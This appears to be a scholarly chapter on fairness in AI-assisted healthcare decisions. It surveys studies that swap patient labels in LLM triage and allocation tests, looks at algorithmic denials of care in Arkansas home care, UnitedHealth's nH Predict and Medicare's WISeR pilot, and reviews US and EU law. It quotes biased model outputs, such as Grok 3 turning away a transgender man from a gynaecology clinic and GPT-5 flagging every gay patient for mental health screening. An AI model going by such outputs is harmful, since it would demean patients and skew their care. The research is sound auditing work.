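A hospital that ranks patients by age, disability or chance of survival can at least cite a difference that might matter. If two patients have the same symptoms and test results, it has a much weaker defence for treating one of them worse because she is Black, gay or poor. Nobody can find two real patients who differ in only one such respect, but an experimenter can write one case, label it in different ways and give each version to a language model. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* explains that if the model's answers differ, the label caused the difference, but that the experiment can't show why the model responded to it.

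### Changing the label

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in Nature Medicine in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The recommendations covered how urgently to see the patient, which further tests to order, what treatment to give and whether to arrange a mental health assessment.

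*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results, reporting that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. It puts the rate of mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups at about six to seven times that of other groups. The models more often recommended a CT or MRI scan for patients with high incomes and more often advised no further tests for those with low incomes.

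The same team (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) then tested GPT-5 on 500 of these emergency cases in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found no improvement on the older GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, whereas GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

Other researchers have studied triage scores. American emergency departments mostly use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) took 9,346 cases based on real hospital records and changed each patient's sex and first name. The score changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano, the most consistent of five models, and in 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Nemotron's changes went almost equally in both directions, so neither sex lost much as a group, although many patients got a different score. DeepSeek-V3.1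 was more one-sided, rating the woman as less urgent than the man about 215 times for every 100 times it did the reverse.

Group statistics could easily have missed this. When Young and Matthews compared DeepSeek's scores with who was later admitted to hospital, the scores were almost equally well calibrated for women and men. Calibration compares the women and men who came in, who may have had different illnesses, while swapping the label compares each patient with an otherwise identical one.

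In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one fact at a time to 352 children's cases. They instructed the models to ignore race, language, housing and similar facts. The table shows how often adding a fact changed the score that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave a case. The last two columns show the results after the researchers trained the model further on triage cases.

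| Label added | Less urgent | More urgent | Less urgent, after training | More urgent, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

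Adding the label "Black" changed the original model's score in 19% of cases, and adding "White" changed it in 16%, with a similar balance between more and less urgent. Much of that effect seems to come from adding any label at all. The two housing labels, however, pushed the score in opposite directions. The further training greatly reduced these effects, and the model still responded to clinical facts. It raised the urgency of every case when the researchers added that the child was having a seizure. Larger models were not reliably better. One medical model with 27 billion parameters kept its original score in only 28% of cases when the researchers added race or language.

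The differences don't always run in the direction people expect from the history of medicine. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models real triage records with every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average score of 2.38 and White men 3.05, so it treated the men as considerably less urgent. Lee and colleagues describe White men as the least preferred group in all the models, but their own averages don't support this. GPT-4o, for example, gave American Indian patients the lowest priority. One model, o3-mini, showed no significant differences.

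Some tests of newer models have found much smaller demographic effects. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, which used dental X-rays, labelling a patient as female moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's prognosis by about 0.04 on a five-point scale, and GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found no significant effect of race or sex in 960 responses from OpenAI's health tool for the public. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients. The lack of a significant race effect is weak reassurance, because the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 against them.

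### Choosing between two patients

In triage, a label changes a patient's own score and affects other patients only by changing their place in the queue. In other experiments, researchers make patients compete directly by asking models which of them should get a scarce treatment. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) described two patients who would each gain about 20 QALYs if treatment succeeded. The chance of success was 85% for Person A and 82.5% for Person B, so the expected gain was 17 QALYs for A and 16.5 for B. They then repeated the question with one extra sentence, such as one saying that B came from a lower-income background.

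The four models, including GPT-5.2, were generally more likely to choose B if B was poorer or someone's main caregiver, and less likely if B was an older adult. Sex made no meaningful difference. These shifts were smaller when A's advantage was 1.25 QALYs and disappeared when it was five. So the added fact worked roughly like a tie-breaker, even though the instructions told the models to focus on clinical considerations.

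People also use social facts to choose between patients. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had nine language models make 14 choices between kidney patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. People had already made the same choices. Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models disagreed more about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents. People chose the less popular patient about 17% of the time, but no model in the comparison did so more than about 6%.

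*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested how people and language models handle the issue that divides luck egalitarians from their critics, which is whether responsibility for past choices should affect what someone receives. In its scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and one of them used to drink heavily, smoke or take drugs. Among human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without that history. Models set to reason before answering did so 9.4% of the time, and other models did so 24.7% of the time. In nearly all their other answers, the models chose to decide at random. The models agreed with people that the patient was responsible for the habit, but they rated allocating the kidney on that basis as much more unfair than people did.

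Models in the earlier kidney study rarely chose to toss a coin when they could. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to their scenario, in which the two patients are otherwise identical and the habit does not affect their medical prospects. If they are right, most of the models were treating the two as like patients. Anderson would approve, since she thinks officials should not judge how responsibly people have lived. A luck egalitarian would disapprove, but might still prefer the models to the human participants in one respect, because the models held patients much less responsible when the patients could not have known about the risk, while the participants' answers hardly changed.

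People also disagree with one another about hard cases. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) put 50 ethical dilemmas to 25 physicians and 12 models. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option, but the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of them. A hospital that used one model would treat like cases alike more consistently than 25 doctors could, but it would also apply any mistaken priority to every patient. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports a possible example, in which 11 models tended to interpret justice as equal distribution more often than as care according to need.

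### When a label is clinically relevant

The label-swapping experiments all assume that the labels shouldn't matter, which is sometimes false. A label is relevant to a medical decision if, among patients whose other recorded facts are the same, those with the label would on average benefit more or less from the care than those without it. Sex can be relevant, for example, because sudden abdominal pain may mean a dangerous pregnancy in a woman but can't in most men. Young and Matthews left 22 cases unpaired for such reasons. Lee and colleagues accept that sex may justify a different triage score, but they assumed that it doesn't because current triage guidelines give no explicit rules based on demographics.

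Relevance also depends on the decision. A patient's homelessness has very little bearing on how soon a doctor should look at a cut hand, but it matters a good deal to whether the patient can keep the wound clean, so it may be a good reason to arrange a follow-up visit. Aljohani and colleagues treat race, language, insurance and housing as irrelevant to urgency unless they alter the clinical facts, but allow that a recent hospital stay or danger at home might be relevant. The original Qwen model raised the urgency of 33% of the children's cases because of worries about safety at home. That could be right for a child with an unexplained fracture but wrong for one with a cough.

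Labels that predict risk on average are the hardest to judge. Suppose undetected depression affects 6% of gay patients and 4% of other patients with the same complaints, and screening is worthwhile when the risk is above 5%. A hospital that followed this rule would screen all the gay patients with those complaints and none of the others. A small difference in risk can therefore produce a large gap in recommendations, so a large gap doesn't prove that a model has exaggerated the risk.

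This defence doesn't fit the GPT-5 results well. Emergency cases vary widely, and a model that considered the label alongside the rest of the record would probably recommend screening for some gay patients and not others. GPT-5 recommended it for all of them, which suggests that the label outweighed everything else. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* also reports that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences in the original experiment. Even when a label predicts risk, as race may in some clinical formulas, it may only be a proxy for something a doctor can ask about or measure.

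Experts can judge case by case whether a difference between patients is relevant. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders compared pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's identity and judged that 91% of the pairs should get the same answer. Using these judgments is better than assuming that every pair should, though they depend on the graders' own views.

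A social fact can also matter morally without mattering clinically. Someone who counts benefits to other people has a reason to save a caregiver, and a prioritarian who compares whole lives has a reason to favour a patient who has been poor for most of her life. For them, Gibson's two patients were not fully alike. In the experiment, the models added such a rule themselves, but a hospital that wants to give priority to caregivers or poor patients should adopt the rule openly and decide how much weight to give it.

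### Whose loss it is

Distributive theorists want to know whether these differences change anyone's care and health, and who is worse off as a result. The recommendations alone can't show this. Suppose a model recommends a scan for 30 of every 100 rich patients with certain symptoms and for 20 of every 100 poor patients with the same symptoms. If 25 in each group need a scan, at least five poor patients miss one they needed, and at least five rich patients have a needless one. If only 15 in each group need a scan, the model could recommend one for all of them and still recommend 15 needless scans for the rich and five for the poor. The rich patients would then be worse off, because a needless scan takes time, may involve radiation and can lead to further tests.

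Other differences are easier to judge. According to *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, the Chinese model Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication, which leaves them worse off if they are in as much pain as men. A higher urgency rating usually helps the patient who gets it, but makes others wait longer when staff are busy. If Qwen2.5-7B triaged patients in a children's emergency department, children in stable homes would sometimes wait behind homeless children who were no more ill. A prioritarian might tolerate a little of this, but someone maximising total benefit would not, because it sends doctors to children who would benefit less.

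Treating everyone alike isn't enough for a distributive theorist either. ChatGPT Health advised waiting a day or two for medical attention in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. If it gave that advice equally often to Black and White patients, it would pass a test of like treatment while endangering patients in both groups.

It is uncertain how much of this would affect patients. The cases are written descriptions, often with the label displayed prominently, whereas in a real record it may be hard to find among pages of notes. Gibson and colleagues suspect that adding a social fact and asking again implies that the fact is meant to matter. Three of their four models tended to shift more towards the socially favoured patient when given their own earlier answer. A nurse might overrule a bad score, or might rely on it because she is busy. Nurses have biases too, so a hospital deciding whether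 to use a model needs to know how nurses and the model perform on the same patients. Developers have already replaced many of the models in these studies. The GPT-5 result is a reason not to assume that the replacements are better, but a hospital can't use it to predict how the next model will behave.

### An insult without a loss

Relational egalitarians can object to how an algorithm treats a patient without first showing that the patient received less care. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), models had to choose which of two patients should get an appointment. For a gynaecology clinic, Grok 3 chose a woman who was not transgender because she "aligns with the typical patient demographic", and suggested that the other patient, a transgender man, might be better served elsewhere. He may need a gynaecologist as much as she does. Even if the clinic found him an appointment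 the same afternoon, it would have treated him as someone who didn't belong there.

Mental health screening for every gay patient raises a similar objection. The screening may do no harm and may help some people. But American psychiatry classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and a patient who comes in with a broken wrist and gets a psychiatric referral because he mentioned his husband could reasonably be reminded of that. On Hellman's account, the referral can demean him even though a language model feels no contempt. The hospital could avoid the insult by asking every patient the same two or three questions about mood, which would also find depressed patients who aren't gay.

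The relational complaint is weaker when a difference in treatment has no such history. If GPT-4o-mini makes White men wait longer for no apparent reason, they have as strong a distributive complaint as anyone else would. But this difference looks more like the odd-date fault than a judgment that White men are inferior.

Hiding the demographic labels sometimes answers both complaints. When Young and Matthews removed name, age and sex, Gemini-3-Flash changed its score in only 0.5% of pairs, down from 11.7%, and agreed with the recorded triage scores almost as well as before. Doing the same for DeepSeek-V3.1 removed its bias against women, but some of it returned when they restored age, which is often clinically important. Asking models to reason step by step is less dependable. It reduced demographic differences in Lee and colleagues' tests and left no significant ones in *Assessing and mitigating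 demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, but it made four of Young and Matthews's five models change their scores more often.

Hiding labels from everyone would create a new problem, because patients often mention their circumstances so that staff will take them into account. A homeless woman who explains that she has nowhere to store her insulin wants somebody to act on it. The hospital can keep her housing status out of the triage score and still tell the nurse who plans her discharge about it.

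## The right to a justification, and algorithms that cut or deny care

Suppose the home-visit programme gives its 600 places to the 600 patients who need them most. A woman who ranks 601st gets a letter that states the decision but gives no reasons. She has no distributive complaint, because giving her a place would have meant turning away someone in greater need. If she has a right to justification in Forst's sense, the hospital has still wronged her by using its power over her without justifying that use to her.

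The patient's complaint is partly about evidence. She can't tell whether the score is accurate, and a hospital that never explains its decisions will probably miss some of its mistakes. The relational claim applies even to a hospital that makes no mistakes, because a correct decision can still treat her as someone who must simply obey. A simple reason can be enough to satisfy this claim. The losers of a fair lottery learn very little about how it worked, but they can accept the reason that everyone had the same chance.

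### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels, whose theory of opportunity could not choose between the four patients competing for one treatment, later worked with the psychiatrist James Sabin on how an institution can make such choices fairly when people disagree. They called their answer accountability for reasonableness. Heinrichs, in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, lists its four conditions:

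1. Publicity: the institution makes its limits on care, and the reasons for them, publicly accessible.
2. Relevance: it explains how it seeks value for money in meeting people's varied needs, using evidence, reasons and principles that fair-minded people accept as relevant when they want terms they can justify to one another.
3. Revision and appeals: people can challenge decisions, and the institution can improve its policies in light of new evidence or arguments.
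4. Regulation: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

The relevance condition has attracted the most criticism. Heinrichs reports Alex Friedman's objection that reasonable people disagree about whether age should count at all, and that people who agree on the relevant reasons may still disagree about how to weigh them. A committee that met all four conditions would have to publish and defend its value of *w* in the earlier points score, but the conditions would not determine which value it should choose.

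Heinrichs adds that a rule can rest entirely on acceptable reasons and still affect groups very differently. An American kidney policy designed to gain the most QALYs per organ favoured close tissue matches. It did not use ethnicity, but most donors were White and tissue types differ between populations, so Black patients received fewer transplants. Giving tissue matching less weight helped Black patients but somewhat reduced the QALYs gained. People who had discussed only whether tissue matching was relevant would not have known that they were agreeing to fewer transplants for Black patients.

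Heinrichs therefore wants institutions to measure a rule's effects before settling on it, and thinks algorithms can help. One example is NarxCare, American software that flags possible misuse of prescription drugs based on facts such as how far patients travel and how many prescribers they see. Doctors who rely on it may refuse painkillers to people who simply live far from a specialist. If researchers used it only to study past records, it could help them find out who has the most trouble getting medicines.

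Researchers can measure the burden of an appeal. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues estimate what people would have to do to reverse an algorithm's decision, and compare that burden across groups. If one patient needs a form and another needs a letter from a specialist 200 miles away, both have a formal right of appeal, but the second will find it harder to use. Heinrichs concedes that somebody has to decide what is worth measuring, and that the results may leave out the problems of groups that had no part in that decision.

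### Explanation and accuracy

A hospital can't explain a decision to a patient if nobody knows the reasons for it. In *"Just" accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) argue that procedural fairness requires systems that allocate scarce care to be explainable, meaning that users can know how and why a system produced a particular result. Otherwise nobody can check whether an irrelevant fact influenced the decision, and it is hard to hold anyone responsible if a patient dies after being refused care.

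For liver transplants, MELD, a common measure of urgency, combines three blood measurements. The British benefit score uses many more facts, but users can still work out how much each contributes. Neural networks may predict survival after a transplant more accurately, but their users can't tell how much each fact counted, or whether a combination of clinical facts is standing in for ethnicity or address.

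The philosopher Alex John London thinks accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works, and he thinks patients need good evidence that a system works rather than an explanation of how it works. Requiring explanations could make the results worse. Many people seem to agree. In a study by Nussberger and colleagues, cited by Rueda and colleagues, people valued both accuracy and interpretability but tended to give up interpretability for accuracy when the stakes were high, as with scarce treatments. Most members of citizens' juries also chose accuracy for kidney transplants, though they preferred explanations in criminal justice.

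London's comparison works better for treatment than for allocation. A patient has a reason to take lithium if it works, but a liver algorithm that works may benefit only other people, and the patient it passes over still has to be able to accept her loss. Evidence that the system saves more lives is a good reason for having it, but doesn't show whether it used the right facts about her. The surveys are important because they show what people would choose before knowing whether they will win or lose, but they don't show that the losers have no claim to an explanation.

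Explanations can also improve the final results. Suppose an opaque model decides correctly for 900 of 1,000 patients and an explainable one for 880. If patients and doctors can use the explanations to correct a quarter of the second model's 120 mistakes, its total rises to 910 correct decisions. If they correct only a tenth, the total is 892, and the hospital must choose between accuracy and explanation. Rueda and colleagues would sometimes allow the opaque model. They find its use easier to accept when everyone will get a bed and the model only sets the order than when some patients will never get one.

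In *Machine learning, healthcare resource allocation, and patient consent*, Webb (2024) considers how opaque allocation affects informed consent, and whether a patient could contest a decision made with a black-box model. Patients consent to their own treatment, and a hospital could hardly let each of them veto its allocation rule. But suppose a doctor offers tablets because an algorithm has ruled out a home visit, and the patient agrees because she thinks tablets are the best care available. She has consented without knowing about an option she might have wanted to argue for. The doctor could at least tell her that an algorithm had ruled out the visit, even if nobody could explain why.

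An explainable system doesn't help if officials won't explain it, as Sarah Meredith found with the liver score. In three American programmes that cut or refused care, the institutions' conduct made it at least as hard to get an explanation as the mathematics did.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people on low incomes to wash, eat and move around at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state introduced an algorithm that used about 60 facts to put each person in a category with a fixed number of hours. Officials wanted similar people to get similar help, which is a sound distributive aim, and some people gained hours. But Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 (Lecher, 2018, *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*). Nurses told people that the computer had made the decision.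 The nurses had no discretion to add hours, so there was little to check on appeal beyond the answers on the form.

The litigation that followed revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. In another case, an assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because he was missing the foot. A distributive test that compared people's hours of care with their needs could have caught both mistakes.

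Such a test would have found nothing wrong if the software had worked and Dobbs's 24 hours had gone to people who needed them more. She would still have had to rearrange her life around a number that nobody could explain to her. Without an explanation, she also could not tell a justified cut from a programming error.

Arkansas lost in state court largely because of how it had introduced the algorithm. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using it on the plaintiffs, who had argued that the state did not properly notify the public of the change. A judge struck the method down in 2018, and the state replaced it the following year. Daniels and Sabin would call the state's handling of the change a failure of publicity. The courts could rule against the state without deciding how many hours of care anyone should have.

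### nH Predict and the promise of a doctor

UnitedHealth, the company behind Impact Pro, also sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In 2023 patients and their families sued, alleging that the company ended coverage based on these estimates instead of doctors' judgment. According to their complaint, Gene Lokken, 91, had a broken leg and ankle, and the company stopped paying for his care after a few weeks on the grounds that he could safely go home. His family then paid for his care for about a year, until he died.

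The complaint also alleges that patients win more than 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal a denial. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 successes. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that are wrong may be below 90%. But if a tenth of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, 998 people would have lost care they were owed, about 55 times as many as the appeals had helped.

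A magistrate judge's *Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. A distributive theorist would want to know how the patients fared, since the company might previously have paid for stays that did little good.

The trial judge in the lawsuit dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract. UnitedHealth had promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. It replies that the patients start from a "faulty premise", because it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage. In principle, a patient who got as many days of care as she needed could still complain that the company had broken its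 promise about who would decide. That is close to a relational complaint, although the patients also want compensation. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they propose to measure their loss partly by how much they overpaid for their insurance.

The magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company does not have to disclose the program's data, rules, source code or medical guidelines. A patient trying to prove that she needed another week in a nursing facility would probably want the guidelines most of all, though this limit may make sense in a contract dispute.

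No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent a wider class, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027. Even if the patients win, the decision will come years after many of them needed an answer. In July 2026 their lawyers filed *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026), asking that the executors of William Hull's estate replace him as a plaintiff.

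### Blank letters in Medicare's pilot

Traditional Medicare rarely requires doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026, it began requiring approval under the WISeR pilot mentioned earlier for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) chose services that it thinks may be fraudulent, wasteful or of little value. Refusing a useless procedure doesn't harm the patient and saves money for other care, so a high denial rate is not in itself unjust.

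The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records in March, arguing that the public lacked the information to judge whether the pilot had adequate safeguards (EFF, 2026). The records it obtained show that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Contractors were supposed to respond within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. According to EFF, doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. Hospitals in Washington reported that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

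PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that CMS officials expected some early differences from Medicare Advantage and thought approval rates would improve as doctors learned what to submit. It also attributes some delays to technical problems rather than AI. Patients in pain suffer just as much whatever causes the delay, and a distributive test should count that suffering even if they eventually get approval.

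Many patients and doctors did not receive proper reasons. Hanson describes letters from CMS showing that in February, 459 cases in New Jersey awaited a decision letter, some after 23 days. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters. Doctors in Washington complained of blank or incomplete letters. As Hanson points out, this doesn't prove that anyone lost necessary care. A distributive theorist would need that evidence before objecting, but a relational theorist could object to a blank refusal now, even if the procedure would have been useless, because the patient has been given no reasons to accept or dispute.

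The records also suggest a distributive complaint that has little to do with standing. Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was fully working. A patient in Washington could therefore have been worse off than an identical patient in Ohio only because a different company handled her request, which resembles the odd-date fault.

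Wrongful denials might still be profitable for contractors despite appeals and quality penalties. Contractors lose their share of the savings from a denial if the patient wins an appeal, and EFF found that poor quality scores reduce their payments by 5% to 10%. Suppose a contractor would earn $1 million from justified denials alone. If it adds wrongful denials worth $200,000 and loses a quarter of that on appeal, it has $1.15 million. After a 10% penalty it keeps $1.035 million, which is $35,000 more than it would have earned from justified denials. CMS has other sanctions, and this example doesn't show that any contractor has done this.

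A distributive theorist will worry that this incentive leads to too many denials. The relational objection applies even to correct denials, because a patient has good reason to distrust a refusal from a company that profits from it. Having a clinician review each denial doesn't remove that conflict of interest.

Neither Hanson nor EFF says how many patients appealed or won. In May, the Government Accountability Office concluded that CMS had effectively transferred some decision-making authority to the companies and should have submitted the pilot to Congress for review. In July, the Senate defeated an attempt to end the pilot in a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The pilot was still running in early December, and CMS plans to continue it until the end of 2031. According to EFF, a 2025 planning document included the possibility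 of adding more urgent services, including cancer treatment and air ambulances.

### What the law requires

American federal law deals more with discrimination than with the reasons given for decisions. Section 92.210 of the civil rights rules of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) forbids organisations that receive federal health funding to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". These range from paper flowcharts to AI, and Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* notes that they include software for deciding whether to approve care. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), organisations must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those traits, and then to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each one.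 Both duties took effect in May 2025. HHS explains in a letter that organisations may choose their own methods of identifying risk.

The duty to identify a tool depends on its inputs. A hospital would have had to identify Impact Pro because it used age and sex, though it did not use race. A hospital would not have to identify a model that used only past costs, however badly it underestimated Black patients' needs, although the general ban would still apply. DLA Piper (2024) makes the related criticism that the rule does not directly address implicit bias.

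In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider rule to the extent that they treated discrimination based on gender identity as sex discrimination. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions*, issued in June 2026, does not list section 92.210 among the affected provisions and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. The department can therefore still enforce section 92.210, but not the vacated protections for gender identity. This makes the section a weaker safeguard for patients such as the transgender man whom Grok 3 passed over for a gynaecology appointment.

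In July 2026 HHS also changed its rules under Title VI, the law at issue in the kidney lawsuits. It announced that it would no longer hold organisations liable under those rules for practices that unintentionally disadvantage a racial group, though it would still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intent. LeadingAge notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But the statute behind section 92.210 borrows its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is now less certain how far that section covers unintended effects. For a distributive theorist this is a serious loss, because the harm the care-management algorithm caused was unintended.

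Some states regulate who can deny care. Since 2025, California has required that a licensed doctor or other qualified professional make any denial based on medical necessity, and has barred insurers' AI tools from relying solely on group data. Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make all or part of a decision to deny care. These laws respond to the complaint that no responsible person considered the patient's case, but a doctor who approves a computer's recommendation without reading the file may still satisfy the wording of some of them. They also give little protection to people on Medicare, because federal law largely governs both the traditional programme and the private plans.

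European Union law comes closer to a right to justification. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the result, so adding a human at the end does not always avoid the rule. In 2025 it considered the case of a customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had been used. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might be. Neither case concerned medical care, but Dobbs could have used a similar explanation to learn which answers had cut her help by 24 hours a week and to check whether they were true.
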